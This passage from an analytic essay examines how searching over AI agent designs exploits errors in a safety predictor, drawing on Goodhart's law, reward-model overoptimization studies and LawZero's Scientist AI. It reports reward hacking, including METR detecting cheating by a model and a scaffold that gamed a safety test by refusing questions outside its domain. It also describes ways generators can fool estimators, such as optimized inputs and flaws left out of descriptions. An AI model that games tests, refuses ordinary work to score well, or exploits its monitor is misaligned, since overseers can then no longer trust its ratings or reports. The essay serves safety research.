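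Reducing the approximation error would not remove the second error. The prior in the Scientist AI proposal is meant to be broad and neutral, for example one that favors causal models with short descriptions. It is neutral in the sense that it ignores whether a prediction would have desirable effects, so it may still misjudge what share of unbuilt agent designs are safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ recognizes the relevant hazards. Their definition of a dangerous Predictor also uses Pₙ, so missing a hazard that left no sign in the data would not count against a Predictor.

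### Calibration on the designs a search selects

Selection alone does not necessarily make a predictor miscalibrated. Suppose the candidates are drawn independently from a population on which the predictor is calibrated at every rating, so that designs rated at 0.1% harm carry a 0.1% risk on average. A design with that rating then carries the same average risk whether it ranks first or last among the candidates. This is no longer guaranteed if the search changes the population.

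Suppose that among ordinary designs rated at 0.1%, 999 in 1,000 have a real risk of 0.05%, and one in 1,000 is of a kind that the predictor misjudges and has a real risk of 50%. Their average risk is 0.1%, so the predictor is calibrated. Now suppose a program generates new designs by modifying whatever scored well before, and the misjudged kind makes up a tenth of the new designs that the same predictor rates at 0.1%. The average risk of a new design with that rating is about 5%, fifty times the rating.

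A predictor could correct for selection if it knew where the designs came from. Bidders in auctions face a similar problem. *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a tutorial with computer code, calls a bid naive if the bidder corrects for noise in the estimate but not for what winning implies about the other bidders' estimates. Its example is an item with a prior mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, with six bidders whose estimates have a noise of 15. A bidder with an estimate of 130 should shrink it to 119. If that estimate turns out to be the highest of the six, the expected value falls further, to about 109, because the other five bidders all had lower estimates.

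A developer who can see every score avoids this surprise if the corrected scores use the whole list. But the Predictor in the July 2026 paper is *stateless*, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. Bengio and colleagues want this because it makes strategies that span many answers harder to carry out. It also means that the Predictor rates each of 1,000 designs as if it were the only one, unless the query mentions the search.

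Telling the Predictor that a search program proposed a design may improve its prediction, depending on what the design's description leaves out. With unlimited computing power and a complete description, this fact would not change the prediction unless the program had information the Predictor lacked. Real descriptions are incomplete, so a design's origin can be evidence about its safety in two ways. Among designs that match the same description, those found by an intensive search may be riskier than the rest. An AI model that proposes designs may also have information about a flaw and leave it out of the description.

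The framework allows the query to include this evidence by recording which system suggested the design, after how many attempts, and whether that system had access to the scores. If the Predictor's training data contains few such searches, the Predictor may still lower its rating by too much or too little.

### How rare confident mistakes become

Bengio and colleagues offer a formal reason to expect few serious misratings. They call a Predictor *epistemically cautious* if the share of queries on which it makes confident mistakes goes to zero as training continues. For predictions of harm, a confident mistake at level ρ is a query on which the Predictor's probability Q is below ρ/2 while the exact posterior Pₙ is above ρ. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.1%, one can set ρ to 0.001, and a confident mistake is then a design whose probability of harm is below 0.05% under Q but above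 0.1% under Pₙ.

The proof assumes that Q comes within a shrinking distance of Pₙ on all but a vanishing share of the queries that arise in deployment. A confident mistake requires a distance of more than ρ/2, so the share of such mistakes must vanish too. The proof adds little to its assumption, which concerns the specific distribution of queries that results from how people and programs choose them after training.

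The result covers the designs that a search finds only if the distribution includes the search's queries, not just ordinary use. Including them means assuming that Q is accurate on queries that a program picked for their high scores. Those queries also change with Q, since each version of the Predictor makes different mistakes for the search to find. A search for unusually good designs seeks out untested conditions, and the paper compares the remaining overconfidence to the failure of well-established scientific theories when experiments first reach such conditions.

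A short list of candidates still gives a limited guarantee. Suppose confident mistakes make up a share ε of ordinary designs, and a developer draws N candidates independently from the same population. The chance that the list contains at least one confident mistake is at most N × ε, so the chance of choosing one is also at most N × ε. If one design in 100,000 is a confident mistake, a list of 1,000 gives a bound of 1%. A list of a million would contain about ten confident mistakes, all with ratings good enough to pass. The bound also fails when the program that generates the candidates learns from their scores.

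The developer also needs accuracy at very small probabilities. A predictor within 0.001 of Pₙ can still rate a design's risk at 0.01% when the posterior risk is 0.11%, eleven times as high. The result holds for every ρ, but the amount of training needed for a given ρ is unknown, because the accuracy claims describe only what happens in the limit.

### Whether a search can coordinate scattered errors

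The safety theorem rests on a different claim, that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which an honestly trained Predictor is very unlikely to make. Bengio and colleagues compare such a pattern of errors to a needle in a haystack and write that finding one reliably requires "optimization guided by a signal of proximity", which the training process does not supply. But after training, a developer who ranks designs by safety score gives the search a signal.

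A search might supply the coordination between errors that training does not, though this is an inference from the paper's premises, not one of its results. Suppose a design is dangerous only if the predictor misjudges five of its features, and the predictor misjudges one version in 100 of each feature. A program that draws complete designs at random would need about ten billion draws to find one with all five errors. A program that varies one feature at a time and keeps each version that the predictor wrongly accepts would need about 100 tries per feature, or 500 in total. For the 10,000 misjudgments in the paper's chatbot example, the same method would take about a million tries, compared with 10 to the power of 20,000 random draws. The search can therefore combine the predictor's errors even if they are unintended and unrelated to one another.

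This arithmetic makes the search look more dangerous than it usually is. It assumes that each error affects the score separately, but a predictor that reasons about the whole design might recognize that features that look harmless individually are dangerous together. The score also rewards low predicted harm, so if truly safe versions of each feature are easy to find, the search will mostly keep those. The danger is greater when the search also rewards capability and the most capable versions are unsafe. The search can then keep only the unsafe versions that the predictor misjudges as safe. This combination seems fairly likely, since developers want capable agents.

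The safety theorem does not cover this possibility, so this possibility does not refute it. Bengio and colleagues generally respond to approximation error by leaving a margin below the limit and abstaining when uncertainty is large. They also suggest estimating the gap between Q and the ideal risk estimate directly, so that the margin can widen where Q is less reliable. Such margins would reject many of the designs that a search assembles from small errors, since each error has to fit inside the margin to get through.

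The formal version of the margin allows a small probability that a query falls outside it. If that probability is 1%, about ten of 1,000 candidates will have errors larger than the margin, and those whose errors make them look safe will tend to rank higher. A margin used in a search therefore has to hold for all candidates at once. Even then, it would cover only the distance between Q and Pₙ, so a hazard missing from the data could go undetected even if the margin holds.

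## Judging when more search makes the choice worse

In the 1,000-candidate example, comparing more designs inflated the top rating, so the chosen design was less safe than its rating, but it was still safer than the design chosen from a shorter list. Extra search becomes harmful when the chosen design's true safety falls as the list gets longer. Whether this happens depends mostly on the predictor's rarest and largest errors, and on which designs they affect.

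### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse. He argues that a system that optimizes a proxy hard enough will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds the real goal, including those caused by mistakes in how people defined the proxy.

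*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can arise when choosing among agent designs.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the earlier calculations, where the more overrated of two equally safe designs wins. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this by far the most benign of the four, since the option with the highest score is still the best one to pick. (As the comparison of familiar and unusual designs showed, that advice fails when some scores are noisier than others.)

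*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads to designs unlike those the predictor learned from. Suppose that, among existing agents, those that ask for human approval more often cause less harm. A search might then find an agent that asks 1,000 times a day, and its operators would approve everything without reading it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical version. A proxy and a goal are correlated, but only points within a certain distance of the center are possible. If we select the point with the highest proxy value, both the proxy and the goal improve at first as the sample grows. With enough samples, the selected point ends up at the edge of the region, where the proxy is as high as possible and the goal is only average.

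*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy, so it doesn't arise when a developer only chooses among finished designs. For example, careful teams may both write long safety documentation and build safer agents, which would make long documentation a sign of safety. A developer who then adds documentation to a design raises its score without making the agent any safer.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goal, such as an AI model that proposes designs and can predict how the developer will rate them. The model can then tailor its designs to get high ratings.

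### Light and heavy tails

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked out when regressional error alone can make further search useless. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the proofs. In their model, a design's score is its true value plus an independent error (s = t + e). The developer keeps only designs that score at least c, then raises c. Taking the best of n designs has much the same effect, because the winning score rises with n.

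If large errors become rare quickly enough, harder selection always pays. The condition is

P(e > x + 1) / P(e > x) → 0 as x grows

Normal errors meet this condition. If true safety also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true safety of the selected designs grows without limit as the threshold c rises. For any safety level L, a design below L needs an error above c − L to pass, whereas a design above L + 1 can pass with an error one point smaller. As c rises, errors above c − L become vanishingly rare compared with errors above c − L − 1. The share of selected designs below L therefore falls toward zero, however high L is.

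The opposite result needs two conditions on the tails, besides a finite mean for true safety. The errors must be *subexponential*, which means that for two independent errors e₁ and e₂

P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

In other words, when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it. Lognormal and power-law distributions have this property. True safety must also have a clearly thinner tail than the errors, so that for some p > 1

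cᵖ × P(t > c) / P(e > c) → 0 as c grows

The average true safety of the selected designs then falls back to the average of all designs. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

How much of a high score reflects true safety depends on how likely extreme errors are. Suppose a design scores ten points above the mean, and the score is the sum of true safety and error, each measured from its own average. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a split of five points each is about 70 billion times as likely as ten points of pure error, so on average half the design's lead is real. Now suppose true safety is still normal, but the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. An error above ten then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while an error above five together with true safety above five has a probability of about 1 in 440 million, so nearly every design with such a score has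 ordinary true safety and an extreme error.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the full proof, which divides the designs by their true safety. Designs with ordinary safety need an error of about c to pass. The error distribution's heavy tail is so flat near c that these designs all have nearly the same chance of passing, so passing is almost no evidence of which are safer. Designs safe enough to pass with little error are too rare to matter, because true safety has the thinner tail. Designs that combine moderately high safety with a moderately large error are also rare, since a single extreme error is more likely than that combination. Very dangerous designs need an even larger error and contribute little.

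If the errors are independent of true safety, selection does no worse on average than a random pick. For any given error, a design passes the threshold only if its true safety exceeds some level, and this requirement can only raise average true safety. Too much search then loses the gains of a moderate search, but it doesn't leave the developer worse off than a random pick would.

Without independence, this protection is gone, and even light tails are no longer enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for options within one point of the average, and all other scores are exactly right. If the errors were that large everywhere, harder selection would raise true value without limit. Making the predictor perfect on exceptional options removes this benefit, because the highest scores now come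 almost entirely from overrated options in the middle. (The paper puts the limiting average at 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since selection still favors the top of the middle group, but the gains stop either way.)

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a more worrying example. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but the worst options have the largest errors in both directions. Selection then drives true value down without limit.

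### Why a divergence penalty does not prevent this

A developer could try to contain the problem by penalizing selection that strays too far from the base distribution, the source of the candidates. Companies do something similar when they train language models on human feedback. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D = sum over all designs of P × ln( P / Q )

where Q is a design's probability under the base distribution and P is its probability of being the final choice.

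Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the scores have a heavy tail. For any target, however high, some way of choosing reaches that average score with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Take all designs that score above a very high threshold c, and raise their combined probability to a/c. They add at least a/c × c = a to the average score. The divergence is roughly

(a/c) × ln( (a/c) / P(s > c) )

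With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than c, so the whole expression shrinks toward zero as c rises.

Suppose again that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and let a be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the method raises the probability of scores above the threshold from one in a billion to 1%. The divergence is about 0.15, less than the divergence from picking the better of two random designs. With a threshold of a million, the divergence is only about 0.0003. In both cases the average score rises by about 15, because scores above the threshold average 1.5 times the threshold. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 could raise their average by no more than about 0.02.

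If the heavy tail comes from the errors, almost all of this gain is error. The chosen design is nearly always an ordinary draw from the base distribution and only rarely a greatly overrated one, so its average true safety hardly changes.

The theorem shows that such ways of choosing exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are trained to score answers the way human raters would. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normal, but it was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens had heavy tails. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main problem for today's reward models, but nobody appears to have measured the tail of a predictor's errors on agent designs.

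### One blind spot in a thousand designs

A search can go wrong without any heavy tail in the mathematical sense. Suppose one design in 1,000 belongs to a blind spot, a kind of design that is unsafe but that the predictor rates above all others. If the developer draws n designs independently and builds the best-rated one, the result is a blind-spot design whenever the list contains one. The probability of that is

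1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The table combines this with the main example, where the other designs have an average true safety of 4.6. For comparison, it also includes a case where the predictor overrates one design in 1,000 regardless of its safety.

| Candidates | Chance of picking an overrated design | Average risk if overrated designs are typical | Average risk if overrated designs have a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
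| 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.36% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.6% | 50% |

(A single random design has an average risk of 1.6% instead of 1%, because the riskier designs pull the average up.)

When the overrated designs carry typical risk, the risk of the chosen design first falls as the list of candidates grows, then rises back to its starting level, much as in the result for heavy-tailed errors. When the overrated designs are dangerous, the risk is lowest with only five or six candidates, and with 30 or more, picking a design at random would be safer.

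The usual checks would probably miss this blind spot, because a random sample of 50 test agents has a 95% chance of containing no blind-spot designs. Shrinkage doesn't help much either. If the blind-spot designs score 12 and have a true safety of 0, they raise the variance of the errors only from 1.0 to about 1.14, which lowers the shrinkage factor from 0.50 to 0.47. The corrected score still implies a risk of about 0.03% for a design whose real risk is 50%.

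Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze a setting similar to this example, in which a safety model filters a language model's answers and a reward model picks the best of those that pass. They call it "safety hacking" when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe. If 1% of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the chance of picking one of them is at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. This can happen even when both models are accurate on average. For any small share ε of such answers, they construct a case in which the typical error of both models is proportional to √ε, yet a number of draws on the order of 1/ε makes an unsafe choice very likely.

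The unsafe options need not outscore every safe one. Let A be the share of all options that are safe, pass the filter and score above some level, and let B be the same share for unsafe options. The chance of an unsafe choice is at least

(1 − A)ⁿ − (1 − A − B)ⁿ

which is the probability that the list has an unsafe option above that level and no safe one. If A is 1 in 10,000 and B is 1 in 1,000, the chance with 1,000 candidates is at least 57%.

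This setting also describes a developer who uses the safety score only as a pass mark and then builds the most capable design that passes. The outcome then depends on whether safe or unsafe designs are more common among the most capable ones that pass. If most of these are unsafe designs that the predictor misjudged, a longer list makes an unsafe choice more likely, even if such mistakes are rare overall. A quantilizer avoids this increase in risk because it picks at random from the best-rated fraction of designs instead of always taking the top one.

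### Early measurements on reward models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers required, so the researchers treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

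One of their two methods was *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the original model has an exact formula

D = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula holds for any independent draws without ties, including designs. A design's rank by score among all possible designs, u, runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. For a random design, u is uniformly distributed. For the highest-scoring of n designs, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) for that highest-scoring design, which equals ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

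| Candidates | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √D, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy, and R is the gain over an unoptimized answer. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, if quality peaked at the best of 100 answers, the best of about five million would be about as good as a random answer, according to the curve.

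Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less under strong optimization. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Making the language model larger hardly changed where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early.

Regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot explain the decline, because true value would keep rising with the score, as in the shrinkage formula. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues had found mostly light tails in the open reward models they examined, and they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. An answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy may also be a bad answer. Both explanations resemble the blind-spot example more than the random-noise example.

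The same kind of curve has appeared in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers.

### Where true quality peaks

In later work, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to locate the peak, which they call the "hacking threshold" in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, average true quality can follow only four patterns as n grows: it rises steadily, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls steadily.

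As stated, the theorem seems too general. Suppose an answer has true quality 1 if its proxy rank is between 90% and 99% or between 99.99% and 99.999%, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the best of n is about 0.7 at n = 23, 0.05 at n = 500 and 0.7 again at n = 23,000. The conclusion does hold if true quality has a single peak as a function of proxy rank. A developer can't assume that about designs, since a predictor may have blind spots at several rating levels.

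In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy exactly right except among its top-rated answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. True quality rose and then fell as n grew. When the proxy was unreliable for the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Some proxies showed a clear peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all. Finding the right n required either gold scores for a sample of answers or a search over settings.

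The pattern also appears on problems whose answers are easy to check. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n selection rises and then falls as n grows.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of search depends on the proxy's training data. In their model, the possible gain is roughly proportional to

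√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the allowed divergence. The limit from K applies to any selection rule. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the model treats every other answer as average. Once K exceeds about ln M, further search cannot add to the gain. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit from M by only about 9%.

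Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth considering can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons.

### From text answers to agent designs

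The divergence formula and the blind-spot calculation hold for any independent draws from a fixed source, so they apply to designs as well as to text. But the value of n at which the peak occurred varied with the proxy's size and training data even within a single experiment, so no measured value can serve as a safe list length for designs.

Choosing among designs is harder than choosing among text answers for several reasons. The text experiments average over hundreds of prompts, and a bad answer does little harm. A developer may build just one powerful agent, and a 5% chance of a catastrophic choice would be unacceptable even if the average design improved. Design searches also tend to build on earlier results, whereas Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude procedures that do not draw candidates independently. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to AI systems that can deliberately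 manipulate the proxy, because their own models were too weak to do so.

Some differences from these studies favor the developer. A good predictor would be far more capable than the small proxies in the experiments, and larger proxies held up better under search. It could also reason from one design to another, whereas in the model of Aouad and colleagues a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. The developer might then be able to search longer with the same amount of data, if the reasoning still works on unusual designs.

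With 50 tested agents, the developer can check part of the curve directly by calculating the average true safety of the top-rated agent in a random group of n, for every n up to 50. Gao and colleagues used the same method to get results for all smaller values of n from one large sample. If average true safety is already declining by n = 50, a longer list is hard to justify. Even if it is still rising at 50, a blind spot that affects one design in 1,000 could decide the outcome of a search through 1,000 candidates.

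## Recognizing a search that exploits the predictor's mistakes

As the earlier example of scattered errors showed, a program that uses the scores to choose its next proposals finds the predictor's mistakes much faster than one that makes independent proposals. A developer therefore needs to know how the candidates were generated as well as how many there are.

### Four ways to produce candidates

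An artificial example shows the difference. Suppose a computer encodes each design's description as 10,000 numbers, in 100 parts of 100 numbers each. Across designs, the numbers are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One number in each part affects true safety, by 0.1 per unit. All 10,000 numbers affect the predictor's error, by 0.01 per unit. The effects add up, so true safety has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 and the error has one of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, as in the main example.

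With *independent proposals*, the best of 1,000 designs scores 4.6 points above the average, and half of that lead is error.

An *evolutionary search* modifies designs that scored well and keeps the changes that raise the score. In an idealized version, the program takes the 100 parts in turn, tries ten versions of each, and keeps the best-rated one, which also takes 1,000 scores. Choosing the best of ten versions gains 0.22 points per part (1.54 × 0.141), or about 21.8 points for the whole design. Half of this gain is again error, but the error is now almost five times as large. Independent sampling would need about 10^53 draws to match this score.

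*Gradient ascent* requires access to the predictor's internal calculations. The gradient gives the effect of every number on the score at once, and the program moves each number in proportion to its effect. A random change of the same overall size would typically alter the score by only a hundredth as much. If the program starts with every number at zero and may move each one by at most 1 in either direction, the 100 numbers that matter for safety reach their limits first, because they have about ten times the effect of the others, and every later gain comes from numbers that have nothing to do with safety.

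| Search | Gain in score | Gain in true safety | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 independent designs | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best of ten versions for each of 100 parts | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Gradient ascent until the important numbers reach their limits | 19.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Gradient ascent until all numbers reach their limits | 109 | 10 | 99 |

The last design has a real risk of about 1 in 2 million but a rated risk below 1 in 10⁴⁹. Thousands of tiny errors mostly cancel in a random design, but in the optimized design they all lower the rated risk. True safety only stops improving in this example, but it would fall if some of the changes that increase the error also made the agent more dangerous.

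Real predictors are not this simple, but optimized inputs do defeat real systems. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk, describes a defense for image classifiers, published at a top computer security conference, whose accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to about 5% under attack. The speaker says researchers know more about testing the robustness of image classifiers than about anything else in the field.

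The fourth method is an *intelligent generator*, an AI model that can work out what the predictor will rate highly, as in adversarial Goodhart. It may not need to see any scores. Even if the predictor is confidently wrong about only one design in a million, a generator that has worked out which one can propose it first, so keeping the list of candidates short offers no protection.

A generator can also learn to exploit the predictor without reasoning about how to do so. If its training rewards high safety scores, it will pick up whatever habits raise them, such as leaving awkward details out of a description. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues more generally that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" model that supervises it if the main system is trained to optimize the helper's output or understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely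 if the main system is optimized for a goal largely independent of the helper.

### A search over agent scaffolds

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, ran an evolutionary search of this kind on real agents. They searched over *scaffolds*, the code that connects several language-model calls into one agent. They started with seven human-written scaffolds, and in each generation the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten more by modifying or combining the best so far. They scored every scaffold on one capability test and one safety test. In the safety test, a language model graded the scaffold's answers to prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. To keep some variety, the program grouped similar scaffolds and picked parents from those in each group with the best trade-offs between the two scores.

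In the safety-raising "blue" mode, the search ran for 20 generations with each of three capability tests. The original scaffolds scored 18.0% to 40.8% on safety and 85.2% to 87.2% on a helpfulness test that did not guide the search.

| Capability test | Highest safety score found | Helpfulness of that scaffold | Safety score of the best all-round scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 86.0% | 83.6% | 86.0% |
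| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 95.2% | 49.6% | 49.2% |

The scaffold with the 95.2% safety score achieved it trivially, by refusing questions outside its domain. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this *specification gaming*, behavior that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without the intended outcome. Selecting on the safety score alone would have chosen this scaffold, even though its helpfulness was 43% below that of the best original scaffold.

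Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4%. That figure matches the improvement of the scaffolds in the table's last column over the safest original scaffold, so it leaves out the scaffold that gamed the test. In the GPQA run, the best all-round scaffold scored only about eight points higher than the safest original, while the one that gamed the test scored 54 points higher. The MMLU winner lost about ten points of helpfulness, so refusals may account for part of its gain too.

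In the safety-lowering "red" mode, the researchers reversed the safety test so that harmful answers earned points. They never told the scaffold-writing model to make the scaffolds unsafe. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst original. Its capability score of 67.7% was well within the range of the originals' scores, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem.

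Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but their figures only weakly support this. The two harm scores have overlapping confidence intervals, and the most capable scaffold from the same run was less harmful than any of the originals. Safety scores changed only modestly when the search did not optimize for safety. What the search optimized for seems to have mattered more than any general tendency toward unsafe scaffolds.

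*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes putting safety tests inside the loop in which an agent improves its own code, so that every new version must pass before it builds the next. This would catch accidental damage, but the refusing scaffold shows how a search can select for passing such a test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards outside the code that an agent can edit. Its experiments also included a scan of the test-run records for signs that the agent had gamed the evaluation.

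### Strong systems with exploitable mistakes

Even a very capable predictor can have mistakes that a search could exploit. Go is a hard test of this claim, because Go programs learn by playing against opponents that try to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The researchers trained other programs solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against a version of KataGo that plays at a superhuman level.

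The programs that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs, because they had learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo rather than to play Go well. They also beat other superhuman Go systems without further training, so those systems shared the weakness. Human experts could copy the strategy and win consistently. A developer who checks one predictor's ratings with a second predictor should likewise expect the two to share some mistakes.

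The core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites later attempts at defense, including more training of this kind and a switch to the transformer, a different type of neural network. In one post it cites, the writer expected KataGo to be only "partially resistant" to the attack by then.

In these experiments, the attackers could play against KataGo as often as they liked, whereas a developer can limit how often a generator queries the predictor. An agent's safety is also far harder to define and check than the winner of a Go game, so mistakes are more likely.

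A capable AI system can exploit an evaluation without being asked to. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these attempts.

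| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A search that kept the agents with the highest raw scores would have favored cheating here, since successful cheating raises the score more than 20-fold. A safety predictor could also favor cheating if it is trained on test results that aren't labeled to show which came from cheating.

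### LawZero's generator and estimator

In their March 2026 overview of Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues split the system into a generator and an estimator, which roughly correspond to the Explainer and the Predictor in the July paper. They argue that only the estimator must be "a paragon of neutrality". The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the system can evaluate them neutrally. Everything the generator does needs the estimator's approval, much as an impartial court rules on charges that someone else brings.

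Their claim about hypotheses and arguments also extends to agent designs. If the estimator evaluates every design impartially, it should not matter who proposed it. But even an impartial estimator makes errors, and an untrusted generator can exploit unbiased errors just as well as biased ones.

Fornasiere and colleagues support the split with an analogy to *provers* and *verifiers* in computer science. A powerful prover that nobody trusts supplies a proof, and a simple verifier that everybody trusts checks it. Suppose an untrusted computer multiplies two large matrices, A and B, and claims that the answer is C. A verifier can test this without repeating the whole multiplication:

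1. Choose a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Compute B × r, then multiply the result by A.
3. Compute C × r and compare the two results.

The results always agree if C is correct, but differ at least half the time if even one entry is wrong. After 20 tests with fresh random lists, a wrong C has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

This guarantee is much stronger than the usual one for a learned estimator. Roughly,

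- sound verifier: for *every* false claim and *every* attempted proof, P(accept) ≤ δ
- learned estimator: for claims drawn from a *typical* distribution, P(wrongly accept) ≤ ε

In the first line, the probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, which the prover cannot foresee, so repeating the test k times lowers it to δᵏ. In the second line, the probability comes from which claim arrives, and an untrusted generator chooses the claim. Asking the estimator the same question 20 times may produce the same wrong answer each time. Averaging over several sets of explanations adds some randomness, but the generator supplies those sets, and averaging does not help if they all lead to the same misjudgment.

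The version of the overview on LawZero's website also cites a paper by Noga Amit and others on worst-case and average-case guarantees for language models, which suggests that Fornasiere and colleagues know of the distinction. The analogy would hold in full if someone could prove that the estimator's errors stay small on every input a generator can produce. The accuracy results described earlier allow exceptions, and an untrusted generator would look for them.

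### Making the estimator harder to exploit

The generator in LawZero's plan must express its causal claims in a form people can inspect. Predictions must pass through a causal model whose variables have ordinary-language meanings, and reusing the same words in many contexts helps keep those meanings fixed. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make goals harder to hide, even if the estimator ended up with unstated preferences.

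Checking an explanation step by step should be easier than judging a design as a whole, but it also gives the generator more chances to get an error accepted. If the estimator wrongly accepts 1% of false steps, a generator that tries 100 different false steps has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Human inspection is valuable here because people probably make different mistakes from the estimator, but they can read only a small share of what a search produces.

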